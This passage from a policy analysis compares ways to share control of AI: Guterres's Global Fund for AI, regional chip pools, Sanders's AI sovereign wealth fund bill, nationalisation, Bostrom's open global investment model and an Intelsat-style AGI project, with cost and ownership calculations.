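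All contributions to the fund would be voluntary. Guterres suggests that large technology platforms donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Even at the higher rate, they would have to process $6 trillion in these transactions to raise $3 billion. He cites as a precedent the charge on airline tickets that helps fund the health agency Unitaid, though passengers in countries with the charge have to pay it. The charge has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, and at that pace the AI fund would need more than 20 years to reach its $3 billion target. Other options include selling bonds backed by donors' future payments, as Gavi has done for vaccines, and cancelling a country's debts if it spends the money on AI instead.

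The Bridgetown declaration named no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung, and this is a bad time to look for them. *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process* (Franczak and Abrar, 2026) describes a sharp fall in development aid and quotes Guterres's warning that the UN itself risks "imminent financial collapse". A small fund could at least work through an existing network of 27 UN-supported training and research centres in five regions (WAM, 2026).

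### What 10,000 chips could do

Nobody has fixed the size of a regional pool, so suppose that 50 countries share 10,000 chips. If the chips run without a break, they provide:

10,000 chips × 8,760 hours = 87.6 million chip-hours a year

Each country's equal share is about 1.75 million chip-hours, the same as having 200 chips to itself. At the rate assumed earlier for inspections, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes:

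10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

This run alone would occupy the entire pool for more than nine months, and a frontier developer also needs many experiments before the final run. Other work takes far less computing power. The table uses the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per weight for each text fragment.

| Job | Chip-hours | Part of one country's share |
|---|---|---|
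| Adapt a 70-billion-weight model using 1 billion text fragments | 290 | 0.02% of a year's |
| Train the same model further on 100 billion fragments | 29,000 | 1.7% of a year's |
| Give a start-up 500 chips for eight weeks | 672,000 | 38% of a year's |
| Train a model the size of Apertus from scratch | 4.4 million | 2.5 years' |
| Make a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 million | 40 years' |

A country could therefore adapt models for its hospitals, courts and schools many times over without using up its share. If all 50 countries agreed to build one model like Apertus together, the pool could train it in about 18 days. These estimates are favourable because real projects lose time to failed runs and slow connections between chips.

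Suppose a country sets aside 100 of its 200 chips to answer people's everyday questions, and each chip produces one answer a second. That comes to 8.6 million answers a day, or fewer in practice because most people ask during working hours. Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, would have far more than it needed, but Nigeria, with well over 200 million, would have only about one answer a month for each person. Because an equal split between countries would give each person a very different share depending on where they live, a real pool would need a formula that also accounts for population and need.

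Equal shares for every country would give people in small countries far more each than people in large ones, so a real pool would need a formula that also took account of population and need.

At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $300 million, a tenth of what Guterres wants for his fund. Buildings, networks, staff and electricity would cost extra. Chips may not be the best first purchase, however. The UN's Scientific Panel thinks countries can adapt open language models at modest cost, using rented computing and carefully selected local data, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The panel considers data the most reusable investment and the one that currently gets the least money.

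### Public computing and open models need each other

A country with 1.75 million chip-hours a year can adapt a strong model only if someone else has trained it and published the weights. Guterres's plan relies on open models because building new ones costs too much and licences for closed ones are expensive. Open release also needs public computing, because a clinic in Malawi gains little from free weights if it can't afford the machines to run them.

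Public developers have their own reasons to publish their models. Taxpayers have already paid for the models, other countries can improve them, and a later government can't take back copies already released. So far, though, public models are much weaker than the best Chinese open-weight models.

If a public model were as good at hacking as Mythos, the government could keep the weights on public machines instead of releasing them, and let people use the model through an API with safeguards. This could still satisfy the test of public access, but users would depend on the government as API customers now depend on a company.

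| | National programmes | Regional pools | Global Fund for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is controlled? | Publicly funded chips and models | Shared chips | Grants and donated services |
| Who controls it? | Governments, universities and, for gigafactories, private partners | Still to be decided | A steering committee including donors and UN bodies |
| Who gets access? | Selected researchers and companies, or anyone for Apertus | Participating countries | The least equipped countries first |
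| How is compliance checked? | Review of applications and use | Still to be decided | Independent evaluation and annual public reports |
| What if a major power stays out? | The programme goes ahead if it can buy chips | The pool goes ahead if it can buy chips | The fund goes ahead with less money |

These programmes can widen access to AI, but none of them restricts what a private company or another government may build, so someone else has to deal with dangerous models.

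### A subsidy for Nvidia?

Much of the money for a chip pool would go to the companies whose power worries supporters of public AI. Nvidia would probably sell most of the processors. For the poorest countries, Guterres's plan combines a little local computing with cloud services, which a few large companies dominate. He also suggests that companies could offer cheap services in return for access to "emerging markets and talent pools". Donated cloud credits could tie students to one provider, much as free credits tie start-ups to theirs.

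Supporters can reply that a public library also buys its books from private publishers, and readers still benefit. That answers the charge of waste but not the worry about concentration. A large public buyer could address that worry by requiring software that runs on several makes of chip and the right to move data without a fee.

Governments could also recover some of the money from the AI industry. The Australian Academy of Science's *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* proposes a levy of 2.5 per cent on the revenue of AI companies, large cloud providers and data-centre operators to pay for public computing. An Australian parliamentary committee preferred to consider requiring large AI projects to set aside some of their computing power for the national interest. Companies might pass a levy on to their customers, but then the industry's users would pay rather than taxpayers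 in general. A levy would raise little in a country with hardly any AI industry, so it can't replace an international fund.

### Old chips and idle chips

A $30,000 chip that lasts three years costs $1.14 per hour. Each hour of use costs $2.28 if the chip is busy half the time and almost $23 if it is busy only 5 per cent of the time. Doubling the chip's useful life to six years would halve these figures. Idle time can therefore raise the cost of public computing much more than early obsolescence does.

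The figure of 5 per cent comes from an analysis of about 23,000 cloud clusters, which TechRadar cites. Companies had bought enough capacity for their busiest day and left most of it unused. The article's author works for io.net, which sells computing power and so has an interest in showing that existing capacity goes to waste. The same article also reports high demand for Britain's Sovereign AI Fund. In three months, the fund received over 200 applications for a total of more than 67 million chip-hours, about three-quarters of what the 10,000-chip pool could supply in a year. People ask for more when something is free, but even a third of that demand would keep a pool fairly busy.

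Sharing should help, because 50 countries are unlikely to have their busiest day at the same time. The harder problem is that tier 0 countries have few people who can use the chips. If the pool gave unused time to whoever applied, it would stay busy, but the region's richest universities might get most of that time. Reserving part of the time for poorer members would be fairer, provided the pool also paid to train their staff.

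Renting would protect a government from owning outdated equipment, but prices and contract terms can worsen quickly. Rental prices for Nvidia's latest chips rose by nearly half in two months in 2026, according to TechRadar, and one large provider extended its minimum contract from one year to three. Older chips remain useful for adapting and running modest models, which would be most of a public pool's work. Owning a basic supply and renting more for unusual projects seems sensible.

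### Political control

A government that funds public computing and AI models can decide whose research gets computing time and influence the models' answers. In 2025 the National Science Foundation, which leads the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), cancelled more than a thousand research grants, many of them on diversity or misinformation. Ministers who disliked a public model's account of a war could similarly interfere with the answers it gives historians.

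The Public AI Network proposes combining independence with binding public oversight, and it admires the BBC's public-interest charter. Such arrangements can be fragile, however. In 2025 the US Congress withdrew about $1.1 billion from public broadcasting. Multi-year funding and independent reviewers would make interference harder. Open publication also helps because outsiders can examine a model like Apertus and keep using an old version if they distrust the new one. Private models would also remain available, unlike under a plan that gives one international laboratory a monopoly.

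A regional pool adds the risk that the country hosting the chips will cut off a neighbour during a dispute. Members could reduce this risk by spreading the machines across several countries, agreeing on the allocation formula in advance and keeping copies of their own data and models at home. They would still need American permission to buy many of the most advanced chips.

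## State ownership and internationally held companies

Public computing programmes leave the ownership of OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals unchanged. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the American public to own half of these companies, and some commentators want the government to take them over completely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom would rather open their shares to investors and governments worldwide.

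### What an owner gets

A share normally gives its owner income, through dividends and a rising price, and votes to elect directors and approve major decisions. It doesn't give physical control of a model, which lies with whoever holds the weights, runs the data centres and can switch them off. On 12 June the US government cut off Anthropic's foreign users with a letter, although it owned no part of the company.

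Companies can also separate income from votes by issuing several classes of shares. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, gives the example of classes with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Suppose a company has a billion shares, each with the same claim on profits:

| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Part of the profits | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
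| A | 900 million | 1 | 90% | 31% |
| B | 99 million | 10 | 9.9% | 34% |
| C | 1 million | 1,000 | 0.1% | 35% |

If the public held all the class A shares, it would get nine-tenths of the profits but could lose every vote.

### How Sanders would acquire half the shares

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* (June 2026), Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from other people's books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment, so the public should share in the wealth. His U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would impose a tax that companies pay in shares instead of money.

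The bill covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Each company would issue new shares to the government until a public fund held 50 per cent of every class. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and a founder's 20 per cent stake would fall to 10 per cent. Founders couldn't keep control through shares with extra votes, because the fund would get half of those too.

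Whenever a company issued more shares, even to its employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number. This would make it expensive to raise money by selling shares. If a company worth $100 billion sold $10 billion of new shares to investors, the fund's holding would rise from $50 billion to $55 billion, while the existing private owners' holding would fall from $50 billion to $45 billion. A company that needed cash for data centres would have a strong reason to borrow instead.

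Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business, so that the public owned only the AI part. By comparison, AT&T had about two years to spin off its local telephone companies. Google has built AI into its search engine, and it is hard to see how it could separate the two in 90 days.

### Who would vote the public's shares

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares. The president would nominate its seven members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. The directors the commission chose for each company would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even if doing so reduced profit.

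Sanders described this as "equal representation" on each board, but his bill requires the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow. With half the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needed a majority. Because many small shareholders never vote, it could also win most contested elections at a listed company, which would put it much closer to full control than 50 per cent suggests.

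The president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025 even though the law gives them the same protection.

The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, objects that one commission would send directors with a common agenda to competing companies. American law bars a person from sitting on the boards of two competitors, to keep the companies from coordinating. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate companies' competitive conduct, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this when every public director has the same goals. Coordination might be welcome if it led all the companies to delay a dangerous model, but the same directors could also help them keep prices high.

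### Paying the public from companies without profits

Each year the fund would spend 5 per cent of its market value on direct payments to Americans and on services such as health care and housing. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Five per cent of that is $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 for each of about 340 million people.

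Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic don't make a profit. Sanders replied, correctly, that the public couldn't lose money because it would get the shares free, but that doesn't explain where the fund's cash would come from. The companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion, since private shareholders would get the other half.

The fund could sell shares instead. Under the bill, no payment can require a sale, but sales aren't clearly forbidden. If the fund sold 5 per cent of its holding each year to pay Americans an income, its stake would fall from 50 per cent to about 30 per cent in ten years, and it would lose votes as it sold.

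The $7 trillion estimate also depends on current share prices. According to NDTV's *Nationalise Us, Please*, Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, said a company's value would collapse if the government took half of it, and would collapse again when public directors arrived. He may be exaggerating, but the commission can't sacrifice profits for public goals and still collect all the income that investors now expect.

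Sanders cites the oil funds of Norway and Alaska as precedents for an AI fund. Alaska's annual payment fell from $3,284 a person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, even though its fund invests in many industries. An AI fund would hold shares in only one industry. It would also give voters a reason to oppose safety rules that lowered share prices, including the pause in Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

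Fortune thought the fund bill unlikely to become law, but Trump has considered much smaller stakes. According to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, he said "I might" when asked whether the government might invest in the two companies. His model is the Intel deal, in which the government invested $8.9 billion for about 9.9 per cent of the shares and got no board seat. OpenAI had reportedly discussed a 5 per cent stake. Such a deal could give the public some income but little say in how the company behaves.

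### Nationalisation and a wartime project

Full nationalisation would give the government all the shares. In July, Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) urged Americans to go further than Sanders. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not own. After readers took his proposal for a bailout, he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that he wanted to confiscate the companies, and suggested giving their owners "$20 and bus fare".

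The US Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property. If half of these companies is worth $7 trillion, buying all of them would cost $14 trillion, about twice what the federal government spends in a year. Sanders tries to avoid this problem by calling his transfer a tax, though shareholders would surely challenge that in court.

Karp thinks companies facing unlimited liability for their models could end up asking the government to "nationalise us, please". Taxpayers might then have to pay for harm a company had already done, so a nationalisation law would need to specify who is liable for it.

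In Italy, the Five Star Movement has called for "state-run artificial intelligence" to protect public institutions from large technology companies. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) points out that the proposal confuses public ownership with technological sovereignty. Private Italian or European companies could also keep data under Italian rules. Italy couldn't nationalise OpenAI, so a state-run Italian model would have to come from a public laboratory or a local company.

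Instead of nationalising an AI company, a government could run a project like the wartime Manhattan Project, in which the US Army set the goal and controlled the sites while companies such as DuPont built and ran plants under contract. Such a project could hire OpenAI's engineers for secret work and leave the company's shares with their present owners. A nationalised OpenAI might go on selling ChatGPT and pay its profits to the Treasury, but a secret project would earn little, and voters would know too little about it to judge it.

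Partners can also lose their place in such a project. Britain sent scientists to the Manhattan Project under a wartime agreement, but a law Congress passed in 1946 ended most of the cooperation. Bostrom cites the project as evidence that American promises to other countries can be short-lived.

### Shares for the whole world

Bostrom calls his own model "basically the status quo". One or several companies would develop AGI under the law of their home country, and people, pension funds and governments everywhere could buy their shares. He suggests a limit of perhaps 20 per cent for any one country. Anyone could buy ordinary shares, but shares with more votes might go only to founders and to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI.

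The home government could still block unsafe products, and the company could refuse to build something the government wanted. Bostrom thinks this is safer than a state project, in which nobody outside the government could refuse. He also expects rich and powerful people abroad to defend a company they partly own. China would probably keep building its own models, but he thinks it might do so less urgently if it also stood to gain from American success.

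He argues that this would be fairer than American nationalisation. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Americans make up 4.2 per cent of the world's people. If they owned AI equally and everyone else owned nothing, the coefficient would be:

1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96

Bostrom estimates the figure for global share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal. But the comparison doesn't account for what people pay. Under Sanders's plan, Americans would get their stake free, while Bostrom's investors would buy theirs at the market price and gain only if AI did better than that price already reflected. Founders would also keep their fortunes under his model.

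The model's main weakness is that the host state could take the company once it became valuable enough. Bostrom suggests several safeguards:

- The host government promises not to nationalise the company or tax it punitively, ideally in laws and treaties.
- The company keeps some data centres, and perhaps copies of the weights, in other countries.
- Foreign holding companies own some of its intellectual property.
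- Several countries hold electronic keys that can stop its data centres.

Each country would use its key to sign regular messages, and the machines would run only while a minimum number of countries kept sending them. If nine countries held keys and the minimum were four, the machines would keep running if five countries stopped but halt if six did. No single government could shut down the company, but two-thirds of them together could prevent anyone who seized it from benefiting.

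### How Intelsat shared power

Intelsat, founded in 1964, was an international organisation that owned a worldwide system of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built the system alone but chose to share it, partly to win over developing countries during the Cold War and partly to keep AT&T from building a private monopoly that served mainly rich countries.

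Members invested money and received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technology. Their votes depended on how much they used the system, measured at first by international telephone traffic. That gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the additional requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 per cent, so Europe could delay such a decision but not block it.

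An American company, COMSAT, managed the satellites. Other countries could own their ground stations, but only the United States could launch Western satellites at the time, so it had more control in practice than its votes gave it. It gave up some of this power in 1973, when a new agreement capped its votes at 40 per cent and began to move management from COMSAT to Intelsat.

Intelsat reached worldwide coverage in 1969, five years after its founding. By the 1990s it faced competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables. Its rules required equal prices, so competition in rich countries brought prices down in poor ones too. The Cold War was over, rich members lost interest in paying for those lower prices, and they privatised the organisation in 2001. A jointly owned AI project could likewise stop serving poorer countries once its richest members no longer needed their goodwill.

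### An Intelsat for AGI

In January 2026 Forethought proposed a detailed plan based on this history, while warning that many of its specifics were probably wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries important to the chip industry, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would need permission for any other training run above 10²⁷ FLOP.

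The United States would own 52 per cent and the other founders 15 per cent together. Later members, companies and individuals could buy 23 per cent, and the remaining 10 per cent would go to countries that followed the rules. Only countries could vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major ones, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

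If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and their shares didn't count in votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent, enough to reach two-thirds by itself. Only the requirement that six of the nine founders agree would then restrain it. Forethought's draft treaty leaves that requirement out, which seems to be a serious gap.

Forethought also tries to share physical control. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and every founder's leaders could shut the data centres down. If technically possible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds agreed. But a model has to be decrypted to run, so whoever guarded the machines might still be able to copy it then.

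In the table, "who controls it?" has separate answers for votes and physical control.

| | Sanders | Nationalisation | Wartime project | Bostrom | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is controlled? | Half of each large AI company | Whole companies | A state programme | One or more private developers | A joint project and large training runs elsewhere |
| Who gets the income? | Americans get half | The US Treasury | There is little to share | Investors worldwide, and the host state through tax | Investors, with 10% for countries that keep the rules |
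| Who votes? | A federal commission has half | The US government | The US government | Shareholders, according to class | Member countries, with 52% of equity for the US |
| Who has physical control? | The companies | The US government | The US government | The company and host state, perhaps with foreign key-holders | The founders jointly |
| Who gets access? | The companies' customers | Whoever the government allows | Mainly the military | Customers the host state allows | Members, with restricted API access for others |
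| How is compliance checked? | Tax filings and published votes | Congress and the courts | Officials with security clearance | Regulators and the company's board | Oversight of large training runs |
| What if a major power stays out? | The US goes ahead | The US goes ahead | The US goes ahead | Its citizens may still invest | It loses AI trade with members if it breaks the rules |

Intelsat is an imperfect guide because AI has far more military value than communications satellites, and private companies already own most of the chips. In 1964 the United States also expected its lead to shrink, so it agreed to have less power later in return for a quick start. A country that expected AGI to make it stronger would have less reason to agree to this, or to keep the agreement once it was stronger.

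### State power over information

Adam Thierer rejects both full and partial state ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft" nationalisation. He argues that either would leave officials deciding which companies and technical approaches deserve support. He also sees a danger to free speech, which he considers greater for AI than for most industries because millions of people get information from a few chatbots.

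Sanders's bill offers some protection by requiring the commission to publish its votes every quarter and report each year on the positions its directors took. But the annual report could leave out confidential company information. If a public director privately pressed a company to change how its chatbot discussed an election, citizens might never find out.

Supporters can reply that the present owners could do the same, without having to publish anything. That is a good argument for disclosure rules, but giving one commission influence over every large American developer would still add to the danger, because a user who distrusts one company's chatbot can now try a competitor's. Thierer would instead use broad taxes and general regulations, which could raise money for the public without giving officials board seats. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is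 Good* (2026) praises both of Sanders's aims, democratic control and shared wealth, but rejects his way of reaching them.

### Countries too poor to invest

Sanders's fund would pay only Americans, although companies trained their models on text written by people around the world. Bostrom's model lets other countries join if they pay. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI has sought, the $3 billion that Guterres wants for his Global Fund for AI would buy about 0.2 per cent of the company.

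Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but argues that they would have even less under an American state project or a company that sold no shares to the public. Charities, churches and governments could buy shares on their behalf. This is a fair reply to supporters of nationalisation, but it relies on the generosity of those buyers.

Forethought's plan is better on this point because it reserves 10 per cent of shares for countries that keep the rules, with half split equally and half according to population. If about 190 countries qualified, Malawi would get roughly 0.04 per cent, worth $560 million if the project were valued like OpenAI. That share would bring Malawi income but not a seat on the governing board, which requires more than 1 per cent of the investment.

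### If the host state takes over

Bostrom's safeguards against expropriation are weakest where they rely on promises. A later Congress could repeal a law against punitive taxes. Sanders's bill would impose the kind of tax Bostrom wants to rule out, since it would halve foreign investors' holdings without compensation. Voters may also object to a promise that stops them from taxing the richest company in history.

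Powerful Americans who held shares would have a reason to resist a seizure, and putting data centres abroad would leave the government with less to seize. The keys would offer stronger protection, but Washington would have to let foreign governments use them to shut down machines on American soil. It currently restricts foreign influence instead, through a federal committee that can block foreign investments in sensitive companies or limit the investors' votes and access to information.

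Bostrom also concedes that the host government might keep the company but ban it from selling its best models abroad. Foreign shareholders would then keep their shares and might still receive dividends. If France had owned 20 per cent of Anthropic on 12 June, French hospitals would still have lost access to Fable 5, because owning shares in a company doesn't include a right to use its products.
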